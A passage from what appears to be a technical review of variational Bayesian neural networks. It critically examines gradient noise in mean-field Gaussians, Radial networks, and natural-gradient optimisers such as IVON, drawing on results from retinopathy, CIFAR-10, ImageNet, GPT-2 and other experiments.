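Suppose a network has D weights, each with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between a draw and the mean is a sum of D squared deviations, each averaging σ². With many weights, the large and small terms balance out, so almost every draw lies about σ√D from the mean.

For a million weights with σ = 0.01, the squared distance of a draw from the mean averages 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, so a typical draw lies 10 units away. More than 99% of draws lie between 9.98 and 10.02 units from the mean. Two separate draws are about 14.1 units apart, because their deviations from the mean are almost perpendicular.

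The density of a Gaussian is nevertheless highest at its mean. Farquhar's thesis resolves the apparent contradiction by writing out the probability of a draw at distance r from the mean, which is proportional to

r^(D−1) · exp(−r²/(2σ²))

The first factor is the volume at that distance, which grows rapidly with r when D is large. The second is the density, which falls as r increases. Their product peaks at r = σ√(D−1) and is negligible except near that radius.

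A distance of 10 units may be harmless. In the example, hardly any weight moves by more than 0.05, and if the weights are typically about 0.05 in size, the mean is 50 units from zero. The effect on training depends on how much the gradient changes over those 10 units.

### How the spread adds noise to the gradient

Near the mean, the gradient changes roughly in proportion to the shift in the weights. If Hᵢⱼ is the change in the gradient of weight i for each unit of change in weight j, the random draw gives the gradient of weight i a variance of

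σ² Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ²

The sum runs over all the weights, so each weight's gradient contains noise from every other weight that interacts with it. Doubling every standard deviation quadruples the gradient's variance. If the weights did not interact, a weight's gradient would be no noisier in a large network than in a small one.

This formula holds only for small σ. In the thesis's experiment on a 512-channel convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over an image), the variance of the gradients exploded once σ exceeded about 0.3. With a unit Gaussian prior, the KL term pulls σ towards 1, well above this threshold.

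The layer has about 2.4 million weights, so at σ = 0.3 the shell has a radius of about 460. A common initialisation gives these weights a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the noise is about 14 times larger than the weights. Noise that large would ruin the network's predictions as well as its gradients.

### Earlier ways to reduce the noise

Some older methods reduce gradient noise without changing the Gaussian. In the simplest version of Bayes by Backprop, all the examples in a batch share one draw of the weights, so increasing the batch size does not average out the noise from that draw.

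Local reparameterisation samples the input to each hidden unit instead of the weights. If a unit receives Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ and its weights are independent Gaussians, this sum is Gaussian with mean Σᵢ μᵢxᵢ and variance Σᵢ σᵢ²xᵢ². Drawing a separate value for every example takes little computation, and with 64 examples it reduces the gradient variance due to the weights by a factor of 64. The method is exact for fully connected layers, but not for convolutional ones, which use the same weights at many positions.

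Flipout, from 2018, also works for convolutional layers. It draws one set of deviations for the batch and flips their signs at random for each example, in a pattern that takes little computation. This makes the deviations of different examples uncorrelated.

Neither method narrows the distribution, so the noise from each example still grows with σ. But because both keep the same family and ELBO, they test the effect of gradient noise more cleanly than a new distribution would. Researchers are still working on the problem. *SGD for Variational Inference* (2026) tackles unbounded gradient variance with preconditioning (rescaling the gradients) and batch sizes that change during training.

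### Drawing a direction and then a distance

A Radial Bayesian network stores the same means and standard deviations as a mean-field Gaussian, but draws its weights differently. The weights for each layer are drawn as follows:

1. Draw a direction: take one Gaussian random number per weight and divide the whole list by its length. For two weights, (1.2, −1.6) has length 2 and becomes (0.6, −0.8). Every direction is equally likely.
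2. Draw a distance: take a single number r from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply the direction by it. With r = 0.5, the result is (0.3, −0.4).
3. Scale and shift: multiply each entry by its weight's σ and add its μ. With deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, the weights move by 0.03 and −0.08 from their means.

The distance between a draw and the mean no longer depends on the number of weights. In a layer of a million weights with σ = 0.01, it averages 0.008 instead of 10. The part of the KL term that rewards wide distributions is still −Σ log σᵢ plus a constant, and the program estimates the rest by sampling. Farquhar, Osborne and Gal report that an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about 1% longer than with Bayes by Backprop.

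### Detecting diabetic eye disease

Their main experiment used photographs of the retina, 512 pixels on each side, to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The networks were variants of VGG-16, an image classifier, with about 15 million parameters each. The Bayesian networks had fewer channels to make up for storing two numbers per weight.

The measure is the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. Guessing gives 50%. In the last column of the table, the AUC covers only the 70% of images about which the network is most certain, and the network refers the rest to an expert.

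| Method | AUC, all images | AUC, 30% referred |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, also used at test time | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| Plain mean-field | 63.6% | 62.6% |
| Mean-field with tweaks | 93.9% | 96.4% |
| Radial | 94.3% | 96.8% |
| Three ordinary networks | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| Three Radial networks | 94.5% | 98.1% |

Plain mean-field training failed badly, but ordinary tweaks recovered 30 percentage points, and the Radial distribution added only 0.4. Typical tweaks include starting with tiny variances, training only the means at first, shrinking the KL term and stopping early. The distribution is still Gaussian with these tweaks, so a Gaussian can predict well on this task. But some of them change the objective or stop training before the ELBO reaches its maximum, so they don't show that the Gaussian with the highest ELBO predicts well.

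The thesis gives standard errors of about 0.04 points for these scores on all images. These standard errors come from resampling the test images, so they leave out the variation between training runs.

A second experiment tested sensitivity to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. It used smaller images, a network with about 1.3 million parameters and 86 random combinations of settings such as the optimiser, learning rate, batch size and starting variance. In every run, only the means were trained for the first epoch. With the mean-field Gaussian, 82% of the combinations did barely better than guessing and 11% scored well. With the Radial distribution, the figures were 39% and 44%.

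### A different result with another network

Later tests did not confirm the Radial network's advantage. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) moved the task to ResNet-50, a deeper network with shortcut connections between layers, and tuned the methods in two rounds of 50 trials. According to the thesis, the Radial network did worse there than a tweaked mean-field network.

In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 on American images and also tested it on images from India, taken with different equipment. The table shows the AUC, averaged over six training runs.

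| Method | US, all | US, 50% referred | India, all | India, 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80.1% |
| Mean-field | 83.3% | 85.5% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
| Radial | 83.2% | 88.9% | 90.7% | 82.0% |
| Dropout | 91.4% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 87.4% |

The Radial network's uncertainty was more useful for choosing which American images to refer, but much less useful for the Indian ones. Its accuracy on all the American images was only 74.2%, compared with 85.7% for mean-field and about 81% for calling every eye healthy. But accuracy depends on the classification threshold, and these networks were trained with extra weight on diseased eyes.

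Both variational methods used Flipout, a smaller KL term and a prior whose mean followed the posterior's, which removes the penalty on the means. Before any referral, they still had a lower AUC than the ordinary network on both sets of images. Flipout did not close the gap, but we can't tell from this test how much gradient noise remained. Band and colleagues used one draw per step because several draws would have required smaller batches.

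The thesis offers several explanations for the disagreement. Researchers had spent far longer refining the tweaks for mean-field networks, and shortcut connections may reduce the noise. Farquhar also admits, "I wanted my method to perform better", and this preference may have influenced the original experiments. The later tests did not include a plain mean-field network, so they don't contradict its failure on VGG-16.

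### Small regression problems

On nine UCI regression datasets, the Radial and mean-field networks had almost the same log-likelihood on seven. The Radial network was better on the energy dataset (−0.91 against −1.05) and on a robot-arm dataset (1.35 against 1.08). According to the thesis, a small difference was expected because these networks have fewer than 2,000 parameters, so their draws lie much closer to the mean than in larger networks. Other methods usually did much better than both.

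The errors on the power plant dataset suggest another problem, that the mean-field network badly misjudged its uncertainty even though it predicted the values well. It had the same root mean squared error as dropout, 4.02, but a log-likelihood of −7.54, compared with −2.80 for dropout. A Gaussian prediction with that error and a suitable constant width would score about −2.8. The scores for the other methods also come from several papers with different tuning, so this comparison is weak evidence about gradient noise.

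### Testing whether the noise does the damage

An experiment in the thesis linked the noise to the failure more directly by keeping the Gaussian but discarding extreme random draws. The KL term was still computed for the full Gaussian, so the gradient was biased but less noisy. With initial standard deviations of 0.12, the truncated version did better than correct mean-field training, and the advantage was largest when each step used few draws.

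But truncation also narrows the distribution. Limiting every weight's noise to one standard deviation, for example, reduces the actual spread to 0.54σ. Training then perturbs the weights less, which could improve the network's predictions even if the gradients had no noise.

Varying the number of draws is more informative. Averaging over more draws reduces the noise but leaves the distribution unchanged, so if noise causes part of the damage, truncation should help less as the number of draws grows. The thesis reports this pattern, which is its best evidence that noise matters. A cleaner experiment would leave out truncation and increase the number of draws until the noise was negligible.

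The thesis also tracks one mean-field training run on the smaller retinopathy images. After about 150 epochs, training accuracy began to fall and the noise in the likelihood gradient rose sharply. The likelihood part of the loss got worse, but the KL part improved faster, so the total loss kept falling. A Radial network with the same settings continued to improve.

Farquhar interprets this as the noise leading the optimiser to improve the KL term at the expense of the fit. But a falling total loss means a rising ELBO, so the optimiser was improving the objective while the predictions got worse. Trippe and Turner's Boston network showed the same pattern, which is evidence against the combination of variational family and objective. The timing doesn't settle the cause either, because wider distributions make the gradients noisier and the average fit worse at the same time.

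### The Radial distribution as a different family

Band and colleagues describe the Radial method as a different gradient estimator for the same variational distribution, but it samples from a different one. All the weights in a layer share one random distance, so they tend to be either all far from their means or all close to them. The weights are uncorrelated but no longer independent.

The same σ also gives Radial weights a much smaller spread than Gaussian ones. In a layer of D weights, a Radial weight has a standard deviation of σ/√D, which is about 0.0002 at σ = 0.3 in the 512-channel layer. The thesis found that the Radial gradients had little noise at values of σ where the Gaussian gradients became extremely noisy, but a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0002 would have little gradient noise too. The hyperparameter test has a similar weakness, since a Radial network starts with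 a far smaller spread than a Gaussian network with the same initial σ.

If the logarithm of the exact posterior is quadratic in the weights, the loss depends only on the weights' means and actual variances, apart from the −Σ log σᵢ term. A Radial distribution with the same means as a Gaussian and σs √D times as large has the same actual variances, and its loss differs from the Gaussian's only by a constant. The best Radial distribution therefore has the same means and variances as the best Gaussian, so if training reached the optimum, the gradients for the means would be equally noisy.

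With a unit prior, an unused weight in a layer of a million weights would end with σ = 1 under the Gaussian and σ = 1,000 under the Radial distribution. The best Radial distribution's ELBO is also lower, by about 0.64 per weight, because the KL term rewards entropy, and a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variances.

In this simple case, the Radial method can reduce the noise only on the way to the optimum. The loss of a real network is not quadratic, but the calculation suggests that Radial networks may do well partly because their actual variances stay tiny throughout training. If so, a Gaussian whose standard deviations start and stay smaller by a factor of √D should do about as well. The thesis suggests something similar, a prior with width proportional to 1/√D, but Farquhar had not seen anyone try it.

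### How much the number of weights should matter

Theory gives another reason to doubt that the shell alone makes training fail. Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Dimension-Independent Convergence of Mean-Field Black-Box Variational Inference*, studied posteriors with a single peak and curvature that always lies between two positive limits. They proved that, if the total noise stays fixed, the number of training steps a mean-field Gaussian needs to reach a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of D. Earlier bounds for a Gaussian that models all correlations grow in proportion to D.

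The noise term in the bound includes Σσᵢ², the squared radius of the shell, which grows in proportion to the number of weights D when every weight has the same σ. But the measure of accuracy is also a total over all the weights, so if the permitted error per weight stays the same, the total permitted error also grows in proportion to D and the two effects cancel. The remaining factor, 22 + 16 log D, rises only from 133 for a thousand weights to 243 for a million.

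The posterior of a neural network has many peaks, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Even with a single peak, uneven curvature can slow training far more than the number of weights does. The bound grows with the square of the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature, so a ratio of 100 multiplies it by about 10,000. Kim and colleagues don't know whether this dependence is unavoidable, but suggest that optimisers using curvature might reduce it, which is the aim of natural-gradient methods such as IVON.

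## The same simple posterior trained with a better optimiser

Shen and colleagues kept the mean-field Gaussian of Bayes by Backprop but fitted it with IVON, which sets both the variances and the step sizes from one running estimate of curvature. Their classifiers predicted better than one trained with Bayes by Backprop and usually better than ordinary networks, so a mean-field Gaussian can work well in a large network. But the published settings imply that IVON stops far short of the highest ELBO, at least on CIFAR-10, so the results don't show that the mean-field Gaussian with the highest ELBO predicts well.

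### Natural gradients

Plain gradient descent treats μ and σ as ordinary coordinates, so a step of 0.1 in μ counts as the same distance whatever σ is. But the step's effect on the distribution depends on σ. Moving the mean of a Gaussian from 0 to 0.1 hardly changes the distribution when σ = 1 (the KL divergence between old and new is 0.005). When σ = 0.01, the two distributions barely overlap, and the divergence is 50.

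Natural gradient descent scales steps by how much they change the distribution. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how fast a distribution changes with its parameters. For the mean of a Gaussian, the Fisher information is 1/σ², so the natural gradient is σ² times the ordinary one. For the same ordinary gradient, a weight's mean therefore moves further when its distribution is wider.

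Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, argues that every variational method has to deal with the Fisher matrix in some way, because the ELBO contains the entropy of q, whose gradient always involves this matrix for Gaussians and related families. At the best q, the natural parameters (for a Gaussian, μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²)) therefore equal a natural gradient of the expected log-likelihood plus log-prior. Bayes by Backprop is another way to solve the same equation, but Khan expects methods that ignore the geometry to take longer, just as linear regression can be solved with one Newton step or many gradient steps. This argument is about speed and doesn't imply that the solution predicts well.

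The Bayesian Learning Rule, which Khan and Rue published in 2023, turns this into an algorithm. For a mean-field Gaussian with prior variance s and step size ρ, one step is

1/σ² ← (1 − ρ)/σ² + ρ (average curvature + 1/s)

μ ← μ − ρσ² (average gradient + μ/s)

where the curvature and gradient are those of −log p(D | w), averaged over draws from q, and the second line uses the new σ². The first line settles at the same balance between prior and curvature as Bayes by Backprop.

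Suppose a quadratic loss has a curvature of 100 for one weight and 1 for another, with no interaction between them. Plain gradient descent diverges on the first weight if the learning rate is above 0.02. At 0.01, the second weight moves 1% of its remaining distance to the minimum per step and needs about 230 steps to get 90% of the way. The natural-gradient step with ρ = 1 takes both weights to the exact answer in one step.

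The update for μ looks much like Adam's. Both divide each weight's gradient by a value based on a running average for that weight. Adam uses the square root of the average squared gradient, while the variational update uses the average curvature. The curvature also determines σ, so one stored number per weight sets both the step size and the uncertainty.

### VOGN and the cost of curvature

Computing the curvature exactly takes too much computation for a large network. VOGN (Variational Online Gauss-Newton) approximates it by squaring the gradient of each training example and averaging the squares, so the estimate is never negative. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa et al., 2019) combined VOGN with techniques from ordinary deep learning and trained networks on datasets as large as ImageNet. Accuracy and speed of convergence were comparable to those of SGD and Adam.

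VOGN squares each example's gradient separately, but standard software returns only the average gradient of a batch, so VOGN needs special code and more computation. In a test by Shen and colleagues on a small CIFAR-10 network, VOGN took 0.68 hours and Adam took 0.38. VOGN also adds to the curvature a damping constant that has no counterpart in the ELBO.

IVON estimates curvature from the random draws that variational training makes anyway. If the loss curves upwards along a weight, the gradient tends to be higher when the draw lies above the mean and lower when it lies below. For a Gaussian this gives an exact identity:

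average curvature = E_q[ gradient × (w − μ) ] / σ²

The right-hand side needs only the ordinary batch gradient. It doesn't require second derivatives, so it also works for ReLU networks.

### IVON line by line

Here the loss is the average over training examples, N is the number of examples and δ is the weight decay. The means start at the usual random weights. The curvature estimate h starts at a constant h₀ for every weight, so the initial standard deviation is 1/√(N(h₀ + δ)). Each training step then does the following:

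1. Draw weights w = μ + σε and compute the gradient ĝ of the loss on a batch.
2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ(w − μ)/σ².
3. Smooth the gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ, with β₁ usually 0.9.
4. Smooth the curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Correct for having started g at zero: ḡ = g/(1 − β₁ᵗ) at step t.
6. Update the means: μ ← μ − α(ḡ + δμ)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate.
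7. Update the standard deviations: σ ← 1/√(N(h + δ)).

A single curvature estimate is very noisy. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1, a draw of w = 0.62 and a gradient of 0.3, ĥ is 3.6. With a draw of 0.38 and the same gradient, ĥ is −3.6. IVON therefore needs β₂ very close to 1. A typical value is 0.99999, which makes h an average over roughly the last 100,000 steps.

The last term in step 4 keeps the variance valid. Without it, a very negative ĥ could push h + δ below zero, and step 7 would need the square root of a negative number. Write P for the current h + δ, and d for the change that plain averaging would make. With the extra term, the new value is

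P + d + d²/(2P) = ½P [ 1 + (1 + d/P)² ]

A square can't be negative, so h + δ stays positive and never falls by more than half in one step. For example, if P is 0.5 and d is −0.75, plain averaging gives −0.25 and the corrected formula gives 0.3125. When d is small compared with P, as it normally is, the extra term has almost no effect. Shen and colleagues took this correction from a 2020 method by Lin, Schmidt and Khan, and simplified the rest of the update.

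IVON stores g and h for each weight, so it needs about the same memory as Adam. At test time, a user can average the predictions from several draws of the weights (Shen and colleagues used 64 for images) or use the mean weights as one ordinary network.

### GPT-2 and ImageNet

Shen and colleagues trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 49.2 billion tokens of web text, with one weight draw per step. They compared IVON with AdamW, the version of Adam commonly used for language models. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.

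| Parameters | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

Averaging predictions over more than eight draws lowered the perplexity further. The improvements are small and may partly reflect differences in tuning. IVON's settings came from a grid search on a smaller model, with a separate learning rate for each model size. AdamW's came from earlier work, and the appendix gives one learning rate for all three sizes. IVON also took 23% longer than AdamW on the smallest model and 19% longer on the middle one, which Shen and colleagues attribute partly to unoptimised code. Still, no earlier variational method had trained such models well.

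On ImageNet they trained a ResNet-50 with 25.6 million parameters for 200 epochs.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| IVON, means only | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| IVON, 64 draws | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |

SGD is the fairer baseline for images, because AdamW overfitted badly on several of the smaller datasets. IVON achieves most of its accuracy gain over SGD even when the network uses only the means of the weights. Averaging predictions over draws of the weights mainly improves calibration. Shen and colleagues suggest that the random draws during training steer the means towards flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. Networks with weights in such regions often generalise well. If that explains the gain, better accuracy alone does not show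 that the Gaussian is close to the posterior.

IVON also beat SGD in most other combinations of network and image dataset. One exception was a small ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. It had an accuracy of 50.9% and a calibration error of 0.060 with IVON, compared with 51.1% and 0.020 with SGD. In a small recurrent network for classifying film reviews, averaging over draws lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 87.7%.

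### The comparison with Bayes by Backprop

Shen and colleagues compared the Bayesian methods directly on CIFAR-10. They used a ResNet-20 with 272,000 parameters because Bayes by Backprop is hard to apply to larger problems. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 90.0% | 0.589 | 0.074 |
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
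| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Dropout, also used at test time | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Five IVON networks | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

Bayes by Backprop, VOGN and IVON all fit a mean-field Gaussian. Bayes by Backprop did worse than SGD in accuracy and calibration, while VOGN and IVON, which use natural gradients, did better than SGD on every measure. This is good evidence that the simple family didn't cause Bayes by Backprop's poor results here. Accuracy differed by a modest 1.6 percentage points, but calibration error fell by 85%.

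IVON's advantage partly extended to unfamiliar images. Shen and colleagues tested how well the CIFAR-10 networks distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers and, separately, of flowers. The AUC on house numbers was 89.2% for IVON, 87.0% for Bayes by Backprop and 86.7% for SGD. On flowers, the gap between IVON and Bayes by Backprop was smaller (89.0% against 88.2%). When the CIFAR-10 test images were distorted, IVON was best at mild distortion, but SWAG was clearly better at severe distortion.

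They also tested the effect of the gradient noise that Farquhar blamed for the failures of mean-field training. Using more weight draws per training step, which changes only the noise, improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10, with diminishing returns. Noise therefore does some harm even with IVON, but a single draw still gave good results, so this much noise doesn't prevent training.

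### Agreement with the true posterior

An earlier version of IVON won both tracks of a competition on approximate Bayesian inference at the NeurIPS 2021 conference. The organisers computed reference predictions with HMC on hundreds of specialised processors, and scored each entry by how closely its predictions matched them. This score is better evidence of an approximation's quality than test accuracy, because a worse approximation can have higher test accuracy.

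On CIFAR-10, the winner chose the same label as HMC for 78.7% of the images. The second entry, which combined several SWAG runs, agreed with HMC on 77.8%, and the third on 77.3%. On a set of medical images, the second entry agreed with HMC slightly more often than the winner did (89.0% against 88.4%). On regression problems, the winner's predictive distributions were closest to HMC's, at a distance of 0.094, compared with 0.166 for the second entry and 0.116 for the third. The published version of IVON did about as well overall, with a distance of 0.075 in regression and slightly less agreement on CIFAR-10.

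The winning entry was a mixture of several separately trained mean-field Gaussians, a richer family than Bayes by Backprop uses because it can cover several peaks of the posterior. Even so, the entry chose a different label from HMC on about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images. The result shows that IVON is a good component for an approximation, but not how closely a single Gaussian approximates the posterior.

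### What else differed

On CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop and IVON used the same weight decay, initial Gaussian and number of epochs, and neither used a cold posterior. The weight decay δ determines the prior variance, because 1/σ² in step 7 equals Nh + Nδ, where Nδ is the prior precision. With 50,000 images and δ = 0.0002, the precision is 10 and the variance is 0.1. For ImageNet, with 1,281,167 images and δ = 0.00005, the precision is 64 and the variance is 0.016. Neither prior is extreme, and the image classifiers did not need an explicitly smaller KL term.

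The GPT-2 runs are harder to interpret. IVON's formula allows any number λ in place of N, and a λ above N amounts to a temperature below 1. Shen and colleagues generally set λ to N, but they don't give its value for GPT-2. The training sequences were about 1,000 tokens long, so N is about 1,000 times larger if it counts tokens instead of sequences. Both the prior variance and the temperature depend on which of the two N counts.

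Data augmentation could also affect the temperature. The paper doesn't state whether the image classifiers used it. If they did, N no longer measures the amount of data exactly, and T = 1 doesn't have its usual meaning. Augmentation would affect Bayes by Backprop in the same way, so it can't easily explain the gap between the two methods.

For GPT-2, IVON also used clipping, which limits the ratio in step 6 to between −0.001 and 0.001 for each weight. Since h started at 0.001, a weight reached the limit whenever its smoothed gradient exceeded about one millionth in size. A gradient of length 1, spread evenly over 125 million weights, would be about 90 times that for each weight. If most weights were at the limit, the steps in their means depended mainly on the sign of the gradient and little on the curvature, so the GPT-2 results would be weaker evidence about natural gradients. The image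 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet did not need clipping.

There is better evidence that the curvature estimate matters. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with the square of the batch's average gradient, as some older methods do, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.6% to 88.8%. The gradients of separate examples partly cancel when averaged, so with batches of 50 this square can be up to about 50 times smaller than the average of the squared per-example gradients, which VOGN uses. The posterior's standard deviations would then be up to seven times too large. So the way an optimiser sets these widths matters a great deal, even with the same posterior family and similar updates for the means.

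### How far IVON stops from the highest ELBO

The initial curvature h₀ strongly affects IVON's results in practice, which would not happen if IVON had converged to the best mean-field Gaussian. The table shows results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with a prior standard deviation of 0.316. The initial values of σ follow from the formula in step 7.

| h₀ | Initial σ | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
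|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.448 | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

The network with the widest initial posterior learned nothing. Its negative log-likelihood is the same as for random guessing among ten classes, but it has the lowest calibration error in the table.

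The settings also show why the initial value of the curvature estimate h matters. If the data don't constrain a weight, its average curvature is zero, and the best mean-field Gaussian returns it to the prior. Training ends before IVON can do this. With batches of 50, 200 epochs are 200,000 steps, and with β₂ = 0.99999, h still contains 0.99999^200,000, or 13.5%, of its initial value. It falls from 0.5 to about 0.068, which makes σ about 0.017. The variance of such a weight is 340 times smaller than the prior's, and weights that the data do constrain have even smaller variances.

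A weight that narrow adds at least 2.4 to the KL term, so 272,000 of them add about 650,000. Fitting the labels of all 50,000 images can raise the log-likelihood by at most about 115,000 over random guessing. A Gaussian that leaves nearly all the weights at the prior and holds those in the last layer near zero would therefore have a much higher ELBO than IVON's solution, even though its predictions would not depend on the images. The run in the table that learned nothing probably also has a much higher ELBO than IVON's solution, because the variances of its weights contributed only about 130,000 to the KL term at the start.

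This calculation is rough because it assumes that the curvature estimates don't average below zero for many weights, but the margin is large. The result suggests that IVON predicts well on CIFAR-10 partly because it doesn't reach the highest ELBO. This fits the early peak of Trippe and Turner's house-price network and the theorems on very wide networks.

The gap between IVON and Bayes by Backprop is hard to interpret without their ELBOs, which Shen and colleagues don't report. Both methods started from the same narrow Gaussian. If Bayes by Backprop widened it more than IVON did, it may have reached a higher ELBO and predicted worse for that reason, which would be evidence against combining this posterior family with this objective. If its variances hardly moved, then IVON mainly found better means, and Bayes by Backprop did worse because it optimised badly.

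GPT-2 may be different, because IVON's solution could have a far higher ELBO than one that ignores the data if λ counts tokens, even though its variances are still too small. Over 100,000 steps, h falls to 37% of its starting value, so a weight that the data don't constrain ends with a variance about 370 times smaller than the prior's, whatever λ is. This adds about 2.5 per weight to the KL divergence, or 1.9 billion for the largest model. With billions of tokens, a better fit could raise the log-likelihood by more than that.

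The variances seem to contain useful information. Shen and colleagues used them on ImageNet to estimate how the loss would change if they left out each training example in turn, and the estimate closely followed the loss on test images during training. But they chose h₀ partly to make this estimate accurate, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

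Later work on language models found IVON easy to substitute for Adam. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports that IVON adds about 1% to the computation, but that some hyperparameters need careful configuration.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) tested IVON in reinforcement learning. Two language models with 7 billion parameters each, Olmo-3 and Qwen2.5-Math, each wrote 16 answers to every maths problem. Training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of its group. B3PO replaces AdamW with IVON and draws one set of weights per step. M3PO and C3PO instead draw four sets and split the 16 answers among them. M3PO compares each answer only with others from the same set of weights, while C3PO compares all 16 together. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved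 on six benchmarks.

| Method | Olmo-3 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 42.99 | 45.37 |
| B3PO | 42.73 | 46.19 |
| M3PO | 43.22 | 46.39 |
| C3PO | 44.04 | 46.88 |

Changing only the optimiser made no clear difference, given standard errors of about 0.5 for Olmo-3 and 0.4 for Qwen2.5-Math. The larger gains came from using several draws to produce more varied answers. This is a good use for a distribution over weights, but it doesn't show that IVON fits the distribution well.

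Before the reinforcement learning, both models had gone through two epochs of ordinary fine-tuning with IVON. After this fine-tuning, fewer than 8% of Olmo-3's curvature values differed from h₀ by more than 10%, so the variances were still almost equal for all weights. Starting the reinforcement learning from these learned values instead of a constant made almost no difference. It ran for 559 steps with β₂ = 0.9999, so h couldn't fall by more than about 5% on average. However, when Venkatkrishna and colleagues replaced the learned variances with fixed, equal ones of matching size, C3PO did worse than AdamW, so even the small differences that IVON learned may have mattered.

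Their posterior was also extremely narrow. For Olmo-3 they used λ = 10⁹, which gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.001, although the training set had only about 17,000 problems. At λ = 10⁸, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.003, training with C3PO collapsed completely. The reward in reinforcement learning isn't a likelihood, so λ doesn't strictly correspond to a temperature, but the result again depends on staying very close to a single setting of the weights.

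### Radio galaxies and a persistent cold posterior effect

Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, compared IVON with Bayes by Backprop and HMC. They trained a small image network to sort radio galaxies into two types, using 584 images for training and 104 for testing. They tried setting λ to 0.1N, N, 10N and 100N, and got the best results with 10N, which is equivalent to T = 0.1.

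| Method | Test error | Uncertainty calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 4.2% | 14.8 | 7 days |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.9% | 12.8 | 40 minutes |
| IVON, T = 0.1 | 3.1% | 8.4 | 25 minutes |
| IVON, T = 0.01 | 3.4% | 12.2 | 25 minutes |

Each test image accounts for almost a percentage point of test error, so the three methods have practically the same test error. The uncertainty calibration error compares the spread of the predicted probabilities with the rate of mistakes. IVON was better calibrated on average, but its calibration error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.1. It was also better calibrated than HMC, so its better calibration probably doesn't come from being closer to the true posterior.

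Mohan and Scaife found that the cold posterior effect persisted with a better optimiser, which suggests that poor optimisation isn't the only reason Bayesian networks need a low temperature. The prior may be partly responsible, because it is very wide at T = 1, with a variance of about 17 for a weight decay of 0.0001 and 584 images. Lowering the temperature by raising λ with the weight decay fixed also narrows the prior, to a variance of 1.7 at T = 0.1. The training images were also randomly rotated, and early stopping was used to choose the final network in every run, so the cause can't be identified from this experiment.

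IVON's uncertainty was less useful for detecting unfamiliar data. It distinguished the training images from galaxies photographed in visible light, but not from radio galaxies observed with another telescope. Bayes by Backprop did better on the radio galaxies, and HMC was the most reliable. Mohan and Scaife conclude that IVON and Bayes by Backprop find qualitatively different solutions to the same objective, and that the faster optimiser isn't necessarily better for every purpose.

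### Divergence in a network of 83 weights

The most negative result comes from a very small network. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) fitted a network of 83 weights to 200 noisy points from a curve. They searched over IVON's learning rate, β₂ and δ, then ran the best combination on 20 new datasets. Training diverged on 14 of them. On the other six, the median negative log-likelihood outside the range of the training data was 2.11, compared with a median of 0.79 across all 20 datasets for their own method.

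The test has several weaknesses. The chosen β₂ was 0.9999, and Shen and colleagues warn that training can become unstable at that value. After 500 steps with this β₂, h keeps about 95% of its starting value, h₀, so h₀ largely determines the variances, but the search did not include h₀. Herbrich and colleagues also describe IVON as averaging squared gradients, whereas the published algorithm uses a different estimate, so their implementation may differ from the original. They also give the size of the search inconsistently, as 128, 160 and 54 combinations. Still, the failures are consistent with the sensitivity to h₀ on CIFAR-10, and Cheng and colleagues also found IVON weak in their comparison of inference methods.

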